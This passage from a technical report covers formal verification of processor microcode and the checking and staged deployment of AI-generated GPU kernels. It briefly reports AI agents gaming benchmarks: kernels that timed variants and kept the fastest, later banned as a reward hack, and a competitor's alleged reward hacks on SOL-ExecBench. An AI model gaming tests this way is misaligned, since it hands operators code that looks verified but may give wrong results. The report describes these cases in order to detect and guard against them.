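Centaur had already proved for many micro-operations that the execution unit's circuit computes this function, and by 2019 it had done so for about 600. About a tenth of the operations, including division and square root, still needed human help with the proof. The model also runs as a simulator, at about 250,000 micro-operations per second in the 2014 version, so an engineer can test a routine before trying to prove it correct.

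If step(s) is the state after one microcode instruction, then

run(0, s) = s and run(n, s) = run(n − 1, step(s)).

The theorems describe what run does to the state between two chosen points in the code. Centaur proves them in ACL2, a proof assistant.

### A division routine with its invariant

An invented routine that divides by repeated subtraction shows how these proofs work. It starts with the dividend n in register g1 and the divisor d in g2. It should leave the quotient in g3 and the remainder in g1. All numbers are unsigned 64-bit integers.

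| Label | Instruction |
|---|---|
| start | g3 = 0 |
| loop | if g1 < g2, go to done |
| | g1 = g1 − g2 |
| | g3 = g3 + 1 |
| | go to loop |
| done | return |

The proof begins with a stretch of code that contains no complete loop. Suppose the program counter is at "loop", g1 holds r, g3 holds q, and r ≥ d. Symbolic execution of the next four instructions gives g1 = r − d and g3 = q + 1, with the program counter back at "loop". A theorem about such a block has the form

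pc(s) = loop and P(s) ⟹ run(4, s) = B(s),

where P is the precondition, here r ≥ d, and B(s) is the state the block should produce. For a short block, a solver can settle this claim by bit-blasting. Blocks that need more mathematics go to ACL2's own prover, with hints from an engineer.

B(s) has to describe the whole machine state, most of which is irrelevant to division. If a routine leaves an intermediate value in a scratch register that no later code reads, the specification copies whatever value the run left there, so the two states automatically agree on that register. This saves a lot of work, but the proof can't detect a wrong value in a register that someone has mistakenly called irrelevant.

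The invariant for the loop is

n = d · g3 + g1.

The equation n = d·g3 + g1 holds at the start, when g3 is 0 and g1 is n. Each pass adds 1 to g3 and subtracts d from g1, and the equation still holds because d(g3 + 1) + (g1 − d) = d·g3 + g1. For 17 divided by 5, the pair (g1, g3) goes from (17, 0) through (12, 1) and (7, 2) to (2, 3). The loop ends when g1 is smaller than d, and then g3 must be the quotient and g1 the remainder.

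The proof must also show that the loop ends. Each pass subtracts d from g1, so the loop ends if d is positive but runs forever if d is zero. The x86 manual requires an exception when d is zero, so a real routine would need to check for that before the loop. For loops that may not end, Centaur's tool also allows a weaker theorem that applies only to runs that finish.

Davis and colleagues state loop theorems in a slightly different way, as the effect of the loop on any permitted starting state:

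g1 becomes r mod d, and g3 becomes q + ⌊r/d⌋.

If r < d, the loop changes nothing, and the claim is true. Otherwise, one pass changes r to r − d and q to q + 1, and the claim for this smaller value of r gives (r − d) mod d = r mod d and q + 1 + ⌊(r − d)/d⌋ = q + ⌊r/d⌋. This method is logically equivalent to using the invariant, but it lets larger proofs treat the entire loop as a single step. Setting g3 to 0 and then applying the loop theorem gives n mod d and ⌊n/d⌋.

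The proof also covers the details of the machine's arithmetic. If the comparison treated its operands as signed numbers, a dividend of 2^63 would count as negative, and the routine would stop immediately with a quotient of 0. Tests with small numbers would pass, but the block theorem above would fail, and the solver could return such a dividend as a counterexample.

Centaur's actual division routine has 54 instructions and divides a 128-bit number by a 64-bit one. Its proof took 11 blocks, of which five describe low-level code and the others mainly combine those five. A routine of about 800 lines that decompresses data while the processor starts up needed about 50 blocks and loops. Its code changed often during the work, so Centaur regularly rebuilt the model from the current design and reran the proofs. Engineers can also use a solver to look for a state that satisfies a block's precondition,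 which guards against the empty specifications discussed earlier.

### The x86 model as the specification

In the 2014 work, the engineers compared each routine with a description written for that routine. The 2019 work compares whole instructions with x86isa, a formal model of the x86 instruction set. Goel and Sumners note in *Using x86isa for Microcode Verification* (2019) that Intel's manuals describe this instruction set in about 5,000 pages, mostly English prose. They created the first version of the model's instruction list by parsing tables in the manuals. Each entry contains an instruction's encoding, its operands, the conditions under which it must raise an exception, and the name of the function that defines its effect.

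Someone still has to turn the prose into those functions, and the proof would not reveal a misreading that the chip's designers share.

Goel and colleagues split the correctness of an instruction into three theorems.

| Stage | What the theorem establishes |
|---|---|
| Decoding | the decoder circuit and the x86 model get the same instruction, or the same exception, from the same bytes |
| Translation and microcode | the resulting micro-operations, run to the end, have the effect that the x86 model defines |
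| Execution | the circuit for each micro-operation computes the function in the micro-operation model |

Combined, they give the statement that for all bytes b and states s,

x86-step(b, s) = rtl-step(b, s),

where the left side is one step of the x86 model and the right side is what the modelled circuits do.

For SHRD, an engineer chooses the operand size and the two registers but leaves the registers' contents and the shift amount as variables. A solver fills in the remaining fields of the instruction with legal values. The tool runs the translator circuit on the completed instruction to get the micro-operations, executes them symbolically and compares the outcome with the definition of SHRD. No one has to write a specification of the translator, or even understand it. If the designers move a routine to another address or use different internal registers, the proof usually works without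 changes. Goel and colleagues say that this process can run automatically for many instructions whose microcode has no loops.

Centaur's presentation *Robustness of formal verification of x86 microprocessors* describes another way to keep proofs stable. The team moved from proving theorems about small units, such as an adder, to proving them about the complete execution module, because a large module's connections and timing change less often.

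The method found bugs that checks of single execution units could not have found. In some routines, a micro-operation treated one of its inputs as irrelevant when the value should have been zero. One variant of a vector instruction ignored the mask that selects which numbers to process. Some other vector instructions failed to raise a required exception. Tests can easily miss these bugs because they are small mistakes in rarely used variants.

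### What Centaur left unproved

By the end of 2019, Centaur had nearly finished the proofs for the decoder and the execution units, but had proved only a small subset of about 3,400 instruction variants correct as complete instructions. Goel and colleagues name memory access and scheduling as the largest remaining gaps. They wrote the definitions of loads and stores by hand and didn't compare them with the circuits. A theorem about a routine that copies a block of memory would therefore depend on those definitions being correct.

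The proofs also assume that the scheduler works. Each one covers a single instruction that starts with nothing left over from earlier instructions. In the division routine, the subtraction must use the value of g1 from the previous pass. If a scheduler fault made it read an older value, the chip would return a wrong quotient even though every theorem about the routine was true. The proofs would also miss faults in the caches, in the mapping of named registers to physical ones, and in the way neighbouring instructions interact.

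Including these parts would make the proofs much harder. Starting from a clean state lets the engineers treat the processor as a single function from one state to another. Otherwise they would need invariants for everything that could be in progress, and these would probably break whenever the design changed.

### Comparing an old version with a new one

Intel has used symbolic execution on microcode since 2003, according to Goel and colleagues. One aim was to show that new microcode remains compatible with the old, which is the subject of *Formal Verification of Backward Compatibility of Microcode* (Arons, Elster and colleagues, 2005). As Davis and colleagues describe it, Intel's method translates the microcode into an intermediate language, executes its paths symbolically and stores them in a database. Engineers can then use the paths to generate tests, check assertions or compare two routines.

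A path consists of a condition c on the starting state and a formula f for the final state. To compare two loop-free routines, a checker can take every path (c, f) of the old one and every path (c′, f′) of the new one and ask a solver whether

c and c′ and f ≠ f′

can all hold for some starting state. If this is impossible for every pair, the routines are equivalent. Suppose an engineer removes a jump from SHRD that skips the work when the shift amount is zero. For other amounts, both versions do the same thing. For zero, the old version changes nothing, so the solver has to establish that the new one changes nothing either, including the flags, single bits that record such facts as whether a result was zero.

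The size of these formulas limits the method. In *Applying SMT in Symbolic Execution of Microcode*, Franzén, Cimatti and colleagues (2010) replaced the usual solver for single true-or-false variables with MathSAT, an SMT solver that can treat a string of bits as one object. They integrated it into the existing verification process and concluded that such solvers have potential advantages over purely Boolean ones.

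Comparing versions suits updates because nobody has to formalise the manual first. But it misses any fault the new routine inherits from the old one, and it flags intended changes in behaviour as differences, which someone then has to review. Davis and colleagues add that nothing in Intel's method connects the intermediate language to the circuits. If the language defines a micro-operation incorrectly, two routines may appear equivalent but behave differently on the chip.

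### Measuring what the tests reach

Where proofs are missing, engineers rely on simulation and need to know which parts of the microcode their tests have exercised. The usual coverage tools measure this for the circuits, but a processor's circuits can reach nearly full coverage once the tests have used every kind of instruction, even if large parts of the microcode have never run. Yu, Son and colleagues show this in *Metric Driven Microcode Verification*, based on their work on Samsung memory products that contain a custom, non-x86 processor.

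Recording which addresses the processor reads doesn't solve the problem either, because the processor may fetch an instruction without executing it. Several operations can also share a piece of code, which then counts as tested even if only one of them has used it. Yu and colleagues therefore check whether each conditional branch has gone both ways. A script reads the assembled microcode, finds the branches and generates two checks for each. The engineers can rerun the script whenever the microcode changes.

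In their processor, the instruction after a branch always runs, whether or not the branch is taken. For a branch at address a, one check therefore looks for the address sequence a, a + 1, a + 2, and the other for a, a + 1, t, where t is the jump's target. They report that this revealed an average of 361 more cases for the tests to cover.

Covering every branch is still weak evidence of correctness. In the division routine, the test 17 ÷ 5 takes the only conditional branch both ways, giving full coverage, but it would miss the signed comparison. Branch coverage also counts each branch separately, so tests can take two branches both ways without trying every combination. It is most useful for finding code that no test has reached.

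### Who is able to check

All these methods need information that processor makers don't publish. Centaur's team had the circuits, the assembler and the meaning of every micro-operation. The public version of x86isa differs from the one the company used, because the internal functions contain proprietary information. Buyers receive microcode updates as files in an undocumented format, often encrypted. They can't replace these with their own because the processor checks for the manufacturer's signature.

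Outsiders therefore have to reconstruct the language before they can check any microcode. *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (Koppe, Kollenda et al., 2019) did this for older AMD processors, which accepted updates without a cryptographic signature. Newer AMD chips became accessible through a flaw in the signature check. A March 2025 notice (Openwall, 2025) describes how researchers could produce updates that these chips accepted as genuine, and how AMD replaced the faulty part of the check.

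In *The Angry Path to Zen*, a talk at the 2025 Chaos Communication Congress, Kollenda presented tools for writing microcode patches for AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 designs and observing their effects. The researchers also read the microcode store of a Zen 1 chip with an electron microscope. Experiments with patches can show what a micro-operation does on the inputs tested, but they don't provide the exact definitions that a proof needs.

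Area41's *Toward Verifiable Microcode* (2026), a conference talk on updates for Zen 5, reconstructs the update file format from public operating-system code and a collection of updates. It separates the descriptive data and signatures from the new code and the part that redirects the processor to it. It also makes initial guesses, based on statistics, at the types of operation in the code and suggests possible jumps. Decrypting the protected parts and classifying the instructions remain future work. The results so far might let an outsider see which parts of an update have changed, but not establish that the new code is correct.

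### Microcode and accelerator code from language models

As of November 2026, no one seems to have published a case of a language model writing a processor's microcode. *CPU-Eval* (2026) tests models on a related task, writing the hardware code of processors. The closest evidence on low-level instruction sequences comes from AI accelerators. These chips have their own instruction sets, for which few examples exist and compilers are often immature. As with microcode, the programmer has to manage small internal memories and data movement directly.

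LARK's developers took their tasks from the *KernelCraft* benchmark (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026). In the original version, a model writes assembly for three accelerators. It gets the documentation, a syntax checker and a comparison of its code's output with the expected values, and can revise the code over 15 to 25 rounds. GPT-5.2 did best of the four models tested.

| Accelerator | Single operations | Combined operations | Complete network blocks |
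|---|---|---|---|
| PLENA | 37 of 50 | 19 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
| AMD NPU | 16 of 60 | 3 of 35 | 0 of 15 |
| Coral NPU | 34 of 60 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 5 |

These pass rates come from tests that accept results within a tolerance, so they don't prove the code correct. Newer models would probably do better. Nie and colleagues partly attribute the differences between chips to documentation, since the instructions for PLENA were nearly three times as long as those for AMD's chip. But the Coral material was about as short as AMD's, and GPT-5.2 did much better on Coral. Coral uses RISC-V, a public instruction set that models have presumably seen in training.

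Familiarity also seems to matter on ordinary processors. *KernelShift* (2026) found that stronger agents matched or beat production code that uses Arm's established vector instructions. They struggled with SME2, a newer extension that requires a different style of programming, though that evidence comes from only 20 kernels. Microcode would be even less familiar, since each manufacturer keeps its microcode language private. A manufacturer could give a model its internal documents, but Davis and colleagues found such documentation sparse even inside the company.

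In *Contour*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) suggest having the model choose settings, such as tile size or loop order, instead of writing instructions. A compiler then generates the code from a machine description that TensorLift has recovered from the circuits. When the researchers repeated the KernelCraft procedure, in which the model writes the instructions itself, on two accelerators, it produced a correct kernel for only 17 of 38 tasks. On PLENA, the model used about four times as many tokens on repairing programs and working out what the instructions do as on making correct programs faster.

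With this arrangement, a model obtained a correct kernel for all 38 tasks, where correct again means that the output passed a numerical comparison. When none of the available settings helps, an agent can add a new one to the compiler. Contour accepts the addition only if the default code stays byte-for-byte identical, every new value of the setting gives numerically correct output, and at least some code becomes faster. A processor maker could use the same division of work for microcode, with a model choosing among rearrangements that a trusted tool carries out.

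Much of the established practice should also work for machine-written microcode. Centaur's theorems concern only the code's effect on the machine, so it doesn't matter who wrote it. A model could also propose the blocks, preconditions and invariants, as LARK's agents do for kernels. If a model speeds up an existing routine, an Intel-style comparison with the old version could check the new one.

Nobody has published a test of whether this works in practice. Centaur's engineers split the division routine into blocks that follow its control flow. A routine produced by a long search for speed might mix its stages so thoroughly that there are no convenient places to split it. The search would also tend to find routines that rely on any error in the model of the machine, such as a hand-written definition of a load that differs from the circuit.

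The theorems also compare only results, so they can't rule out timing leaks like those in cryptographic code. The division routine above has such a leak because it loops once for each unit of the quotient, so its running time depends on the quotient. A manufacturer that accepted microcode from a model would need a separate rule for timing, and would have to use simulation and tests of the finished chip to check memory access and scheduling.

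## Putting checked code into service

A kernel that has passed its checks still has to run on a particular chip, and the program that calls it may be unchecked. A fault in either can produce wrong results even if everything proved about the kernel is true.

### What a passed check leaves on trust

LARK and RACER can check PTX, but a GPU executes machine code. NVIDIA's assembler, ptxas, translates PTX into machine code. It is closed-source and NVIDIA doesn't fully document the machine code, so outsiders can't easily compare input and output as Alive2 does for LLVM. The translation includes choosing registers and ordering the instructions. In the CUTLASS example from the section on races, ptxas also added a wait that the source lacked.

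Tests on a GPU run the compiled machine code, so they also check the translation to machine code for the inputs they use. They should run exactly the machine code that will go into service. Some CUDA programs contain PTX that the driver translates only when the program loads, and Triton normally compiles a kernel when a program first calls it. A server with a different driver or compiler may then run machine code that nobody has tested. Compiling once, testing the result and installing the same bytes everywhere avoids this problem.

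Some generated kernels contain several variants and choose one while running. For a low-precision attention layer, the agents of Qu and colleagues wrote kernels that timed the variants on first use and kept the fastest. The project later banned this as a reward hack. In service, such a kernel could choose a different variant on another machine, possibly a variant that the tests never ran. An agent replaced the timing with a fixed table that assigns a variant to each input size. This reduced the speed by 6%, but later versions recovered the loss. In another kernel, fixing the choice also greatly reduced the amount of checking needed, because only 12 of 68 configurations remained in use.

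A proof also depends on its model of the machine. LARK's developers test each operation on random operands, which can reveal a wrong formula but probably not a missing rule about the order of memory accesses. *Race conditions in persistent kernels*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, describes such a rule. Recent NVIDIA chips access memory in two ways, through ordinary instructions and through asynchronous ones such as bulk copies. When a thread waits for an asynchronous copy to finish, the wait usually also makes the copied data visible to ordinary instructions. To make ordinary writes visible to asynchronous instructions, the programmer has to add a fence. Without one, if a thread writes a result to shared memory and then starts an asynchronous copy to global memory, the copy may send the old contents. A checker whose model treats every write as immediately visible would accept this kernel.

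The program that launches the kernel has to meet the contract's conditions on every call. A wrapper, which is a small piece of code that runs before the kernel, can check the tensors' sizes, number types, alignment and layout, and whether any memory regions overlap. These checks are quick because they don't read the values in the tensors. Checking that every input is finite requires reading those values, so a contract that excludes infinities is harder to enforce.

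A wrapper can't easily check timing. If the program launches the kernel on one stream while another stream is still writing the kernel's input, the kernel reads a mixture of old and new values. Zhang and colleagues state that LARK assumes the program respects the interface, so its theorem doesn't apply to such a call. Whoever reviews the kernel's contract should also review the wrapper and the launch code, especially if the same model wrote them and the kernel.

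A defective chip can return a wrong number without reporting an error. If the kernel is repeatable, running the same machine code on a second chip of the same type should produce identical bits. A difference suggests a hardware fault, or a race or uninitialised memory that earlier checks missed.

### Kernels that pass a demanding benchmark

SOL-ExecBench tests kernels more widely than KernelBench does. Its 235 problems have 3,957 workloads, or about 17 sets of input sizes per problem, and the official site checks each submission on all of them. doubleAI's *WarpSpeed approaches Speed of Light on Blackwell* (23 May 2026) describes further protections. The benchmark runs each submission in a separate process, moves the data to new addresses so that a kernel can't identify its inputs by address, and times work on every stream. But most of these measures protect the timing, and doubleAI asks how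 well the benchmark detects wrong results.

doubleAI competes with Cursor, the company behind a code editor, whose agents had also submitted kernels. It attributes the largest of the few leads that Cursor's kernels had over its own to reward hacks. That is a competitor's account, so it needs independent confirmation.

A more dramatic claim from the same month seems to be garbled and shouldn't be used as a failure rate. According to this claim, 235 AI-generated kernels from top submissions, supposedly by DeepSeek, Qwen and others, gave wrong results or crashed in real workloads. But 235 is the number of problems in the whole benchmark, and Cursor explains that NVIDIA took those problems from models including DeepSeek and Qwen.

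Qu and colleagues required every candidate kernel in their search to match the reference on all of a problem's official workloads. Most kernels that set a new speed record for their problem then went through an additional check, which ran them on other sizes and extreme values and looked for memory errors. In the period measured, 95.9% of the checked kernels passed, so about 4% failed despite being correct on every official workload. These were intermediate versions from one system, judged by that system's own check, so the rate for finished kernels could be quite different.

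One of the kernels that failed computes gradients for an attention layer. Its fastest early version rounded 32-bit numbers to 16 bits so that it could multiply them on the chip's matrix units. The error stayed within the tolerance on the official sizes, but it grew with the number of terms in each sum, and the kernel failed on some other sizes. The agents fixed this by splitting each number into parts that together keep more digits. The fix reduced the speed from 5.73 to 4.17 times the benchmark's baseline, but later versions built on the repaired kernel reached 15.20 times.

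Another kernel was correct at every size but overflowed in 16 bits on extreme inputs. Qu and colleagues dropped it, although the best remaining kernel ran at about 0.48 times the baseline's speed. In service, it would be better to keep the baseline until a fast and correct kernel exists.

The site marked the final kernels for all 235 problems as correct, but Qu and colleagues stress that the kernels have been tested but not proved correct. The formal tools they examined don't model the asynchronous matrix instructions and copies that most of these kernels use. Qu and colleagues also have not yet run the kernels in a system that serves a language model, where they expect a smaller gain because such systems already use well-tuned kernels.

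### Releasing a kernel in stages

It makes sense to estimate the gain before starting a release. Agarwal and colleagues point out that earlier studies measured how good generated kernels are, but not how much of a real model's running time they could affect. If a kernel accounts for a share f of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the whole program speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s).

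With f = 5% and s = 2, this is about 1.026. A 2.6% gain can be worth a lot of money to a large operator, but it may not justify the checking for a small one.

A staged release starts by running the code on inputs recorded from the service. These contain the sizes and values that callers actually use, so they can reveal gaps in the tests and the contract. For a kernel used in training, the trial should include a complete training run, because small errors in the gradients can accumulate. Shah and Shrestha compared their gradient kernel with a 64-bit reference, then used the kernel to train five related models.

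In the next stage, the new kernel runs beside the old one on live inputs. Users still get the old kernel's result, and a program checks that the two results agree within the contract's tolerance. When they disagree, a 64-bit reference can show which one is wrong, since the fault may be in the old kernel. The new kernel should work on copies of the inputs in a separate process, preferably on a separate GPU. If the two kernels shared a process, a stray write could corrupt the live result, and an illegal memory access would usually stop all further GPU work until the process restarts.

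A long run without a failure gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. If each call fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in N calls is (1 − p)^N, which falls below 5% when p exceeds about 3/N. A million comparisons without a failure therefore give 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 calls in a million fail. At a billion calls a day, that still allows up to 3,000 failures daily. The estimate also assumes that future inputs resemble the compared ones and that the comparison would have detected every failure.

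The new kernel can then start returning results to users, first for a small share of calls and only for sizes that it has been checked on. The wrapper sends every other call to the old kernel:

if the size, number type and layout are on the approved list, call the new kernel; otherwise, call the old one.

The approved list grows as checks for further sizes succeed. Operators should also measure speed at this stage, because a correct kernel can still be very slow. Agarwal and colleagues cite a normalisation kernel that passed KernelBench's correctness test but ran 300 times slower than PyTorch.

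The old kernel has to remain usable as a fallback. It should keep handling a few calls, so that the operator notices if a later software update breaks it. Switching back doesn't repair earlier errors, so a training run that has used wrong gradients has to resume from a copy of the model saved before the new kernel went into use.

These precautions matter at Meta's scale. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes the company's system for generating kernels for several kinds of chips and reports 100% correctness on 480 combinations of operation and platform, speedups of 1.25 to 17 times on production workloads, and development times of hours instead of weeks. The 100% is a share of these combinations, not of all possible inputs. Meta's infrastructure handles hundreds of trillions of inferences a day, so an error in one inference per trillion would occur hundreds of times daily.

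A new kind of chip may have no old kernel to fall back on. According to *KernelEvolve*, missing kernels force Meta to split a computation between machines, which adds 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay. The same arrangement could serve as a fallback, but operators would have to plan for the delay. Otherwise, under time pressure, they may be tempted to keep using a suspect kernel.

### Checking a matrix product while it runs

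Some operations have a check that costs much less than repeating the computation. For a matrix product C = AB, the best known is Freivalds' test, named after the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds. It picks a vector r whose entries are 0 or 1 with equal probability and compares

A(Br) with Cr.

If C is correct, the two are equal in exact arithmetic. Computing Br first and then multiplying by A avoids a full matrix product.

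Suppose C is wrong, and let D = AB − C. Then D has at least one nonzero entry, say d in row i and column j. The test misses the error only if every entry of Dr is zero. Choose all entries of r except r_j. Entry i of Dr is then some fixed number z if r_j = 0, and z + d if r_j = 1. These two values differ, so at most one of them is zero. Each round therefore misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2, and 20 independent rounds all miss it with probability at most

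2^(−20) = 1/1,048,576.

The kernel must finish before the test draws r. Otherwise, a kernel with access to r could return a wrong C that passes the test.

For n × n matrices, each round takes about 3n² multiplications, while the ordinary product takes n³. For n = 4,096, the cost of 20 rounds relative to the product is

20 · 3/n = 60/4,096 ≈ 1.5%.

The overhead in time is higher because the test has to read all three matrices from memory. This adds at most about a fifth to the time of a 16-bit product, by the H100 limits in the section on test harnesses. Running the rounds one at a time could mean reading the matrices 20 times, which would take longer than the multiplication. It is better to put the 20 vectors side by side in a matrix R and compare A(BR) with CR. Testing one product in 20 then reduces the average overhead to about 1%.

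Rounding means that the two sides differ slightly even for a correct product, so the test needs a tolerance. Suppose the entries of A and B are standard normal numbers and the kernel stores C in FP16. A typical entry of C has a magnitude of about 64 and a rounding error of about 0.013. An entry of Cr adds up about 2,048 of these entries, and if their errors are independent, the total error is about

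√2,048 · 0.013 ≈ 0.6.

This assumes that the test keeps its own intermediate results in 32 bits, so they add little error. A limit of 3.6, six times the typical error, would keep false alarms rare.

With this tolerance, the test can miss a small error in a single entry of C. An entry that is wrong by 2 changes Cr by at most 2, which is within the limit, so the bound of one in a million no longer applies. An entry that is wrong by 64 exceeds the limit in about half the rounds, as in the exact case. Errors that affect a whole row are easier to find because they add up. If a loop ends one step early and leaves out the last product in every entry of C, each of those entries is wrong by only about 1, but an entry of Cr is typically wrong by about 45.

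For 8-bit integers with 32-bit totals, the test needs no tolerance. It works even if the totals overflow and wrap around, provided the test uses the same 32-bit arithmetic, because the two possible values of the entry still differ by d.

Freivalds' test doesn't depend on how an error arose, so it covers translation errors and defective chips as well as faults in the kernel. It requires A, B and C to be in memory, so it can't be used on fused kernels that never store the product. It also can't detect writes outside C. For other operations, the algebraic properties from the section on test inputs can be used in the same way.

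### When to check again

A verdict applies to a particular kernel, contract and environment, and some changes to any of these invalidate it. The table lists the most common such changes.

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| new tensor size or layout | proofs and equivalence checks for fixed sizes | the check for the new size, and tests around tile boundaries |
| new number type | tolerances and protection against overflow | all numerical tests, and any proof that depends on the changed code |
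| new compiler, driver or runtime | the link between the checked code and the machine code | tests on the GPU, and proofs if the checked PTX has changed |
| new chip | assumptions about timing, memory and rounding | all tests on the new chip, and a review of the machine model |
| new calling program | the contract's conditions on inputs, memory and launch | a review of the wrapper and launch code |
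| new range of input values | tests based on the old range | tests with recorded values from the new workload |

A change of size does not require a new proof if the new size meets the conditions of a general theorem, such as Kuiper's. The only checks to repeat are the numerical tests, which are needed because longer sums can produce larger rounding errors.

The software version can determine whether a faulty kernel runs. Version 6.4 of AMD's ROCm software launched Wafer's faulty kernel, but version 7 will not launch it. Wafer switched to version 7 for future tests. It also clears PyTorch's store of reserved GPU memory between runs, because leftover data could make wrong results look repeatable. An update can also make working code fail, for example if a new compiler stops adding the wait in the CUTLASS example. Similarly, a microcode update changes something that proofs about ordinary processor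 code assume.

A new range of input values is easy to overlook because it can arise without any change to the software. If someone replaces a model's weights, the kernel may receive larger numbers and overflow in 16 bits. Recording the largest input magnitude on a sample of calls would reveal the change.

An operator can track these changes by storing each verdict with fingerprints of the contract, the source and the machine code, along with the compiler, driver and chip versions. When the service starts, the wrapper can compare this record with the current environment and use the old kernel if anything differs. The tests usually take minutes, so the operator can repeat them after every update. Proofs take longer, but a proof about unchanged PTX remains valid under a new driver, so only the tests of the PTX's translation to machine code have to run again.
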